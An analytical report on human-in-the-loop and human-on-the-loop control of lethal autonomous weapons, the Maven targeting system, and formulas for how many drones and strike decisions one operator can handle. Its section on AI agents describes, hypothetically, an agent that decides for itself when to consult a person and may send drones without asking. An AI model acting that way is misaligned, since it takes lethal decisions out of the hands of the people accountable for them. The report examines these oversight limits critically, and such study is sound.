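# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Control of Lethal AI, and the Concentration of Trigger Authority

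## What human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two arrangements for human control over weapons whose software can find and attack targets. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after the system is activated. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a gun that automatically detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, in 1980. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but still share no definition of one (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

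Suppose an armed drone circles above a road, and its software classifies a vehicle below as a rocket launcher. With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture to an operator and keeps circling. It fires only after the operator studies the picture and presses a button to approve. If the operator steps away from the screen, the drone doesn't fire and the vehicle drives off.

With a human on the loop, the same picture appears beside a twenty-second countdown and a button marked "cancel". If the operator steps away, the drone fires when the count reaches zero. With the human out of the loop, a commander launched the drone an hour ago with instructions to attack any rocket launcher inside a marked area. The drone fires as soon as the software's confidence score for a target reaches a set threshold, and no one can cancel the strike.

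The main difference between approval and veto is what happens when the operator doesn't respond. An operator may be distracted, unsure, overwhelmed by alerts or cut off by a jammed radio link. In any of these cases, a system that requires approval holds fire, while one that allows only a veto goes ahead with the attack. Requiring approval therefore tends to lead to missed targets, while relying on a veto tends to lead to mistaken strikes. This probably explains why militaries first accepted automatic fire for defence against missiles and rockets, where a missed target can sink a ship.

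Jamming gives militaries another reason to let drones attack without human approval, since a drone that needs approval can't attack once its link fails. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. Its onboard sensors and software let it keep operating where radio control is impossible.

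The labels do not indicate how long the operator has to decide. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) reports that Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, sends an operator a recommended response, and the operator must decide almost instantly whether to order fire. This is still a form of approval. The report also quotes the writer Peter Singer, who says the operator of C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, has half a second to veto. But it also quotes a US Army publication in which the C-RAM operator "certif[ies]" the target, which sounds like approval. Which description is right depends on what C-RAM does when the operator does nothing.

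A single weapon can also switch between having a human in the loop and a human on the loop, depending on how a force operates it. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun installed for testing on the border with North Korea in 2010, needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which Just Security reads as a human in the loop.

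### Which loop?

Military planners divide an attack into a series of steps called the kill chain. In the case of the drone, sensors first find something on the road. Software or an analyst then identifies it as a launcher and locates it precisely enough to hit. The launcher is chosen over other targets, and a weapon is selected to use on it. The attack is authorised by a person or by a preset rule. The weapon then strikes, often steering itself to the target, and the result is checked to see whether a second shot is needed.

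"The loop" can mean this whole chain or only the authorisation near its end. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes a human in the loop as someone who explicitly authorises each stage. The nearest American equivalent, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is far more permissive. It allows the machine to find, track and identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition. The operator must still decide which targets to engage, but nothing else. So a weapon may have a human in the loop whether its crew acts at every step or only one.

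The training card works through an older case, the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, which entered service in 1991. A pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance to the target, so a claim about human control means little until the speaker names the step.

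Much military AI works only on the early steps. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the order to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, so the term covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with none. The distinction matters legally because the US directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that only draws up a target list seems to fall outside it. But if an officer approves every name on the list without checking, the software has in effect selected the targets. Just Security also points to plans for "agentic warfare", in which AI would plan and carry out several steps in a row, and finds it unclear how the American categories would apply. The network connecting the weapons could then be autonomous even if no single weapon counted as autonomous.

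### From the Moon to the battlefield

The idea of a person supervising a partly independent machine comes from engineering. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan (1967), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to operate a mechanical arm on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to make the round trip, so an operator who steers every movement is always reacting to an old picture. They proposed a computer-controlled unit that could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, extended this work to underwater machines and examined the operator's role at different levels of automation.

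By the 1980s engineers called this supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as one or more people setting the initial conditions for a computer, adjusting it now and then and receiving information from it, while the computer runs the process through sensors and motors. The name comes from an analogy with an office supervisor, who gives general directions that staff turn into detailed actions before reporting back in summary. The human supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. In their simplest example, lift doors close automatically, but an operator who sees a late passenger can veto this by pressing the button that reopens them.

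Sheridan and Hennessy also noted that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. The same difficulty arises with weapons. Sheridan and Hennessy used the term "fanning out" to describe how one supervisor with one computer can direct many lower-level systems, so the number of machines per person was part of the subject decades before anyone discussed drone swarms.

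Military planners began to speak of loops as drones spread. *Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted a US Air Force document predicting that humans would increasingly "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'". The report sorted robotic weapons into the three classes now in common use. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input. The report called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", including any on-the-loop weapon with supervision so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

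### The American categories

The Pentagon issued the first version of its directive two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, and it used different terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the two sets of terms, and the Congressional Research Service still matches them the same way. "In the loop" corresponds to "semi-autonomous", "on the loop" to "operator-supervised autonomous" ("human-supervised" in 2012), and "out of the loop" to "autonomous". However, the Pentagon's "autonomous" is broader than "out of the loop" because it includes operator-supervised weapons.

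Other authors define these categories differently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, calls on-the-loop systems "semi-autonomous" and classifies Iron Dome as out-of-the-loop because a human's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's.

| Term | If the operator does nothing | US category, as the Congressional Research Service matches it | Examples in *Warfare* |
|---|---|---|---|
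| In the loop | No attack | Semi-autonomous | A pistol |
| On the loop | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous | A self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a person has selected |
| Out of the loop | The attack goes ahead, and nobody could have stopped it | Autonomous | Sentry guns, Phalanx, Iron Dome |

The self-aiming rifle belongs in the first row under the test of silence, because it will not fire until a person selects a target. *Warfare* sorts weapons by what a human can realistically do, while the usual method sorts them by the human's formal power. Both approaches have merit, but a reader who mixes them will put the same weapon in two categories.

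Even the usual match between human-in-the-loop control and semi-autonomous weapons is loose. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, so one human decision can cover several attacks. The Department of Defense says this group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether the commander or the drones selected those targets. The directive's 2023 text does not settle the question. The White House ordered the Pentagon to review that text in 2026.

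People also disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist, because they define them differently. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has found and destroyed enemy radars since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security.

### Is it a loop at all?

The training card notes that "in the loop" is not a term of formal British or American doctrine, with one American exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review specifies which actions the loop covers, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

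*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the loop metaphor itself, which it traces to one of Sheridan's diagrams. In the diagram, a sensor informs a controller, the controller drives a motor, and the sensor picks up the result. A person can join that circuit and so be literally in a loop. Systems that help to make decisions usually have no such circuit, because information arrives from many sources and the decision does not routinely go back to those sources. Everyday usage adds to the confusion, since a colleague who is "kept in the loop" receives news and normally need not act. The paper compares careless use of "in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures the public without showing that the human has any effect. It cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone,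 particularly on decision tasks.

Wilson and colleagues object to the loop metaphor for decision software in general, and their objection fits some military systems better than others. The Phalanx does run a loop, in which it searches, tracks, fires, checks the result and can fire again. A program that gives an officer a ranked list of targets is much more like the systems they have in mind. For such programs, it is better to drop the metaphor and ask, as they do, who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything.

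### Who holds the authority, and how many

Trigger authority is the power to authorise or stop a system's use of lethal force. When a human is in the loop, whoever can approve an attack holds it. When a human is on the loop, it includes the power to halt an attack. When the human is out of the loop, the people who set the weapon's limits and switch it on hold almost all of this authority.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants and aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and call off an attack that proves unlawful.

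Human Rights Watch argued that a machine could not meet these standards alone, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding their intentions. The lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher disputed its legal case in *Out of the Loop* (2013). The duties hold under all three arrangements, but people must meet them at different moments: at each approval, during the seconds when a veto is possible, or before activation. Theories of "meaningful human control" are attempts to define how much understanding and time people need to meet these duties.

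Whether a person approves each attack is a separate question from how many people share control of the weapons. An officer who carefully approves each strike by a hundred drones is in the loop every time, but alone holds a power that once required many crews. A hundred crews might each switch on an automatic gun and approve no individual shot, yet no gun would work without its crew. Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator". Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve every attack. That concern is about the operator's attention, and better software might address it. Human Rights Watch also worried that abusive leaders could use fully autonomous weapons against their own people without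 fear of mutiny. Putting one obedient operator back in the loop would do little to reduce that risk, because a mutiny needs soldiers whose refusal matters.

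## Tracing which decision the human makes

An assessor can find out what a person in a targeting system actually decides by following one target from the first sensor reading to the damage report, noting at each step what the machine does, what a person does and what that person can see. The last of these matters because an officer who approves a strike from a summary has judged only the summary and may not know what it left out.

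The Maven Smart System is a useful case to practise on. US forces use it to find targets and plan strikes, including in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It fires nothing itself, so it is a decision-support system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI into military work. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, implies that roughly 80,000 people now use the system. Many of its details are secret, so the account below relies on public demonstrations, training material and interviews.

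### Following one target

Take the launcher on the road again. This time a drone films it and the video goes to Maven.

| Step | What the machine does | What a person does | What the person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Combines many feeds on one map | Connects sources and selects algorithms | The combined map, but not what the sensors missed |
| Detection | Labels objects and draws a yellow box around possible targets | Usually nothing | The boxed objects; anything the software missed looks like background |
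| Validation | Shows the label alongside other data | Confirms or rejects the label | The image, and any other source covering the same place |
| Choosing a weapon | Proposes and ranks ways to strike | Picks one | Time to strike, distance and fuel for each option |
| The order | Passes the request along | Orders the strike or approves a colleague's request | The assembled file on the target |
| Damage assessment | Displays sensor feeds and stores the results | Judges whether the strike worked | The site, as the sensors show it |

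The last column is partly inference, because the demonstrations show the screen but not the heavy filtering behind it. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and CSIS reports that the number has grown since.

At validation, seemingly the first human decision, the analyst judges only whether an object is a launcher, not whether to attack it. *Kill Chain*, an essay by the historian Kevin Baker in Artificial Bureaucracy, reconstructs the next steps. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection and put it in a queue. The target then moves across columns on the screen, one for each stage. None of those clicks authorises an attack, but they lead everyone who handles the object later to see it as a target. Baker cites Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who studied special operations in Iraq and found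 that once a target had its own slide, people had more difficulty questioning the assumptions behind it.

A list of weapon options ranked only by time, distance and fuel would put the quickest strike first, regardless of what was near the launcher, because those factors measure how convenient a strike is for the attacker. CSIS says the same interface also shows where civilians are. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists estimating collateral damage among the tasks that AI tools now support. If software produces that estimate, the officer who judges proportionality needs to know how often such estimates are wrong.

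Accounts differ on how the order is given. Baker writes that, depending on who is using Maven, it either sends the chosen option to another officer for approval or moves it straight to execution. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes a request that the chain of command must approve. Both accounts may be true of different units, so an assessor has to find out which setting applies.

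Many targets never pass through a yellow box, because staff stored them in a database before the war. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes how this process works without Maven. Intelligence staff build a list of thousands of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches each target with a munition. A lawyer advises the commander, who decides. Planners turn the list into a war plan, and operations staff break that into orders for aircrews, up to two days before the strikes. Forecast International thinks Maven compresses at least some of these stages, but says its account of the software is somewhat speculative.

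For a target of this kind, the last person in the chain may decide very little. A guest commentary for RUSI gives the example of the lead B-2 pilot in the 2025 attack on Fordow, an Iranian nuclear site. Over the preceding years, other people had chosen the target, the weapon and the number of bombs. Making these decisions in advance can be a good form of human control, but an assessor who interviewed only the pilot would miss it.

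### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence that Maven replaces people is Probasco's conclusion that a cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had "more than two thousand staff members". The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

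The study doesn't define "performance" here. It gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate, and it deliberately leaves out operational details. It describes the system as it was several years ago, and CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since.

The 2003 half of the comparison is even less reliable. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force news report from the war, describes that cell as a "25-person team" inside the air operations centre. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary, puts the staff of the whole centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. The "two thousand" therefore appears to count everyone at the centre, which was also running an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties. In 30 days the campaign included 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other fleeting targets, about 28 a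 day in total.

Maven replaced almost nobody if the twenty soldiers matched only the output of the small cell, but nearly everyone if they matched that of the headquarters. The actual reduction was probably in between, since the 2003 cell depended on planners elsewhere in the building and had to consult them before any attack. Software that puts the planners' information on one screen could replace much of that work. But the exercises don't establish a ratio of a hundred to one, and they didn't test the system in a real war. Tech Brew nevertheless applied the figure to Iran, writing that AI "apparently" reduces the team to about 20.

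Probasco reports that Army leaders also hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. A decision to dismiss a target counts, so this does not mean 1,000 strikes. Baker divides the decisions among 20 people and gets one every 72 seconds for each person, assuming nobody pauses or checks anyone else's work. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target.

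### A thousand targets in a day

On 2 March 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, he also described "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against "this particular target set" and mentioned "hundreds of pre-planned targets". Many commentators nevertheless took the number of strikes as proof of what AI targeting can do.

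Caine did not say what share of the first day's targets came from the prepared list. It was probably large, and the pace of the campaign also suggests this. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), from a group that monitors civilian harm, notes that the US total had passed 2,000 after four days. That is roughly 330 a day after the first day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon also slowed after the first day, from 1,600 targets to 280 on a day later that week. This pattern is only suggestive, because it could come from a force working through a stored list or from one that fired its missiles in a single opening salvo.

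CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no baseline. The U.S. Air Force's figures for 2003 add up to almost 20,000 aim points struck in 30 days, or about 660 a day. An aim point is a single spot where a weapon should land, and one target can contain several. Most of the 2003 aim points were part of the fighting around ground troops. Airwars warns that targets, strikes and munitions are separate counts with no standard ratio between them. The tenfold claim is therefore hard to check against these figures.

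An assessor can learn little from the daily total about how carefully anyone decided. Staff may have spent weeks on a bunker that had been on the list since 2024 and minutes on a launcher that appeared that morning. Preparing targets early is also risky because circumstances can change after the decision. One building on the prepared list, in the town of Minab, had become a school.

### What language models and agents add

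Maven uses computer vision, which is older than today's language models, to find objects in images. Language models arrived late in 2024, when Palantir and the AI company Anthropic agreed to bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, says language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible responses. The models can also process thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. An unnamed official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Both accounts come from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites.

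Sources disagree about whether Claude chose targets in Iran. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's report that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Baker replies that language models in Maven summarise documents and answer queries, but detect nothing. Forecast International likewise says Claude coordinates other parts of the system and does not directly recommend targets. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because one model could detect a launcher while another sorts the list it appears on. Sorting also matters, since busy staff start at the top of the list. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it is unclear exactly how, and how much, the Americans used any of these tools in Iran.

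AI agents would take over more of the work. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as databases, drones and other software. It breaks a goal into steps, carries them out, checks the results and repeats until it reaches the goal. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines a commander who believes a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks which one. Nobody programmed the older software to answer that question. An agent could search every camera feed, find a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes and name the most likely truck.

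The agent settles many questions that a person used to settle. Davidovic's main concern is that initiative and interpretation move to the machine before anyone is asked to approve anything. Conventional software consults a person at points that engineers fixed in advance, such as when a confidence score is low, but an agent's language model determines when to consult someone. If its stored record shows that tree shade once altered the colour of this type of vehicle, for example, the agent might accept a lower score or send another drone without asking. Even if engineers write a rule about when to ask, the model has to interpret it. The agent also breaks an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals, which it reorders as conditions change. And because its memory keeps growing, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator.

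Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it helps explain why a force hit one target and not another. Most of that explanation lies in the operation's aims and the data about possible targets. If an AI agent interprets both, a person's final approval of the strike is "window dressing", because it explains little about the choice of target.

Davidovic considers the objection that a human still makes the final decision. She answers with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the murder scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but an innocent person faces trial because of what the officer left out. Another reply is that people exercised judgement when they built and tested the agent, but she thinks this is too remote from any particular strike. A third is that people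 could monitor the agent as it works. She doubts they could keep up without a second AI to watch the first, and then they would be judging the second AI's reports.

The prosecutor example is persuasive, but the argument may apply too broadly. Commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected, and few would say they therefore exercise no judgement. However, a commander can ask an analyst why a report is missing and discipline one who hid it. The prosecutor's decision is hollow because she has no way to learn about the video. An officer who could open the discarded evidence, and had time to read it, would be much better placed. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how a particular system is built and how much time its users get.

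There is little public evidence of how far militaries have got with such agents. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, is built around one. But the Pentagon clearly wants them. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, one of its offices offered a $100 million prize for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for autonomous vehicles.

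### Does fused data help people judge?

Supporters of Maven say it gives people more room for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. They moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems, which could introduce errors. Much of the data went unread. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says AI lets leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to GZERO Media.

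Some of the evidence supports them. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon programme noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. The older, slower process also led to terrible mistakes. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy after American analysts used a street address and outdated maps to estimate the position of a Yugoslav supply agency, and each review relied on the one before.

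Whether people judge better depends on what commanders do with the time the software saves. Suppose a cell works 100 hours and, on Cukor's figures, spends three of them on analysis. If software took over all the gathering, and the staff and the number of targets stayed the same, each target could get about 33 times as much thought. If commanders instead cut the staff to a thirty-third of its size, or took on 33 times as many targets, each target would get as much thought as before. The 20-person cell and the aim of 1,000 decisions an hour both suggest a move towards smaller teams and faster decisions. Fortune (2026) quotes Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, as saying that machine recommendations now arrive "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but cites no error rates.

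Slowness sometimes had value in itself. Baker describes Air Force officer John Fyfe's study of the 2003 air operations centre, where British officers led some shifts. They worked under stricter rules and reconsidered the risks before approving a strike. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The rules may explain this better than the pace does, but a system that measures only speed would count the officers' extra review as a delay.

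### Questions for an assessor

These questions help find the real decision points in Maven or any similar system. The assessor should put them to the people who use the system as well as those who bought it, and ask for records of particular strikes.

- Where did this target come from, and when did a person last compare it with fresh evidence? For a stored target, the main decision may be years old.
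- What question did each person answer? "Is it a launcher?", "is it lawful to attack?", "which weapon?" and "now?" are separate decisions, and sometimes nobody has answered one of them.
- In this unit, does the chosen option go to a second officer or straight to execution? Who can change that setting?
- Who chose the confidence thresholds and the criteria for ranking? If a contractor or a distant headquarters did, some of the decision was made there.
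- What did the software discard, and could the approving officer open it in the time available?
- Did each reviewer look at separate evidence, or at the same file as the last reviewer?
- If the system includes an agent, which rules about stopping or consulting a person are fixed in ordinary code, out of the language model's reach?
- How many minutes of human attention did each target get on the busiest day, counting everyone involved?
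- If this strike had hit the wrong building, whose judgement would explain why?

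## Working out how many weapons and targets one person can handle

One person can send a hundred drones across a town with a single order but cannot properly examine a hundred targets in the few minutes that follow. An assessor therefore needs to know both how many machines an operator can keep working and how many decisions to attack the operator can make with enough time for each. Engineers have studied the first question for more than twenty years, but they have much less evidence on the second, which matters more for human control.

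### The fan-out formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives a simple formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. The formula uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

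Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. During those 100 seconds, the operator can help five other drones for 20 seconds each before returning to the first. The fan-out is 100 ÷ 20 + 1, or 6 drones.

Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction time grows as the operator takes on more robots. Before giving an instruction, the operator has to pick the robot that most needs help, work out its situation, plan its next move and put that plan into a form the robot accepts. With more robots, picking one takes longer, and so does catching up on a robot the operator last looked at several minutes ago. Olsen and Goodrich thought catching up was probably the main limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, however capable the robots. An operator who turns from a drone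 over a bridge to one over a market has to learn the new scene before judging anything in it.

The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A worse problem for weapons is that the formula ignores what happens when the operator is late. A drone that circles harmlessly until someone helps it could have the same neglect time as one that fires at the wrong truck.

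Early measurements suggested that one person could handle only a few robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and a colleague found diminishing returns beyond about eight simulated robots in a search task. *Plan or not* (2014) describes a search-and-rescue experiment in which the fan-out was 1.66 for a robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could. These figures are specific to the robot, screen and task tested, so an assessor can't apply them to a weapon.

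Engineers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, used it to decide how many drones to give each person. People in its pilot studies needed about 38 seconds to take manual control of a drone and 51 seconds to replan its route. Each drone required some kind of attention about every 263 seconds. Together with the shorter times for take-offs, these figures imply a fleet of roughly ten drones per person.

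### Drones that have to wait

The basic formula assumes that drones need help one at a time and that the operator always notices. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) drops both assumptions by adding to the formula the time a drone spends waiting for the operator.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 5 seconds lowers the fan-out in the example from 6 to 5, because 100 ÷ 25 + 1 = 5.

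But waiting time grows with the size of the fleet. A standard queueing model, often used for a mechanic who looks after several machines, gives an idea of how fast. Suppose each drone runs for a random time, averaging 100 seconds, before it needs help, and the help takes a random time averaging 20 seconds. With six drones, the average wait is about 28 seconds, and at that wait the formula gives a limit of only three drones. With four drones, the average wait is about 13 seconds and the formula gives four, so on these assumptions the operator can keep up with at most four.

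Another rule of thumb gives the same answer. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each drone in the example takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so four drones would keep the operator busy two-thirds of the time, and six would keep the operator busy all of it.

An operator whose average workload is manageable can still be overloaded at times. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning study, used times measured with a single robot to estimate that one person looking after ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the task. Put into the basic formula, the same times would allow more than 30 robots per person in the most demanding task and more than 100 in the least demanding. But the study warns that its averages do not limit how many robots need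 help at once or how long they wait. It suggests pausing a robot until the operator is free. This is safe for a robot that handles test tubes, but an armed drone that pauses while following a moving truck may lose the truck.

When the operator can only veto, a delay may instead let the drone fire before anyone has looked. Suppose the four drones in the queueing example call the operator because they are about to fire, and each allows twenty seconds to cancel. In nearly a quarter of cases, the countdown would run out before the operator turned to the drone. Anyone checking a veto system should therefore compare the veto window with the longest waits on a busy day rather than the average wait.

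### Four armed drones in a simulator

Cummings and Mitchell also ran an experiment in which twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator replanned when something unexpected happened, and in most versions armed and fired the weapons.

Each person used one of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, and the next was a graphical timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods and suggested schedule changes. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired unless the operator vetoed within 30 seconds, which put the human on the loop.

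Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones queued behind others. Including all the waiting cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The veto version had the smallest drop, but 36 percent is still a lot for a system that had taken over the routine work. People can also lose track of events when they have too little to do.

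Operators who received the scheduling suggestions unexpectedly became fixated on smoothing out future busy periods and lost track of what the drones were currently doing. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that, in the harder session, these operators weren't effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

This is weak evidence for setting a limit on real weapons. Only three people used each display, and they always had four drones, so nobody tested the calculated fan-out figures with larger fleets. The researchers measured delays but did not measure whether people vetoed the right shots. They describe their formula as an upper limit, and I expect that a person can judge shots well for fewer drones than it gives.

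### Moving a group and judging its targets

The limit doesn't apply to individual drones in a swarm, because the formula counts only things that need separate attention. If fifty drones obey one order as a group, the group takes up 20 seconds of the operator's time, just as a single drone did. An operator who can handle six single drones can therefore handle six groups of fifty, or 300 drones, and 3,000 if each group has 500.

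*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military swarm system, says that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, but more slowly when one command serves many robots. The operator then has to rely on software to divide up the work, choose routes and prevent collisions.

The time needed to judge targets doesn't shrink in this way. Say the fifty drones find fifty vehicles that might be rocket launchers, and the operator needs 20 seconds to look at each. Looking at all of them takes almost 17 minutes. Identifying the first vehicle correctly doesn't help much with the second, which may be a fuel truck or a bus. Adding drones means the operator needs even more time, because they find more vehicles.

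The operator can save time by approving an attack on a whole group, such as a column of tanks, but the software then decides which vehicles belong to the group. Group approval may be reasonable if the column stays together in open desert, but not if it scatters among civilian traffic.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic. They assume that a person deals with one robot at a time, and their measure of neglect time does not separate the robot's capability from the operator's behaviour. The second criticism matters for weapons because an operator who trusts a drone too much will leave it alone for longer, and a careless study could record that as a more capable drone and a higher fan-out.

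### Seconds per decision

For targets, the more useful calculation is the approval load:

Seconds per decision = 3,600 × number of people who may approve ÷ decisions per hour

At the US Army's hoped-for rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, each member of a 20-person cell has 72 seconds per decision if everyone has the authority to decide. If only five people do, each has 18 seconds per decision, however many analysts prepare the files. The table also shows what happens if approvers are busy 70 percent of the time, in line with the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

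| People who may approve | Seconds per decision, working without a break | Seconds per decision, busy 70 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 50 |
| 5 | 18 | 13 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Eighteen seconds may be enough to confirm that a clear picture shows a rocket launcher, but it isn't much time to open a second source, check when the picture was taken or ask who is in the house next door. People in the *FleetScape* pilot studies took about twice as long just to get control of a drone that had lost its position or was about to hit something.

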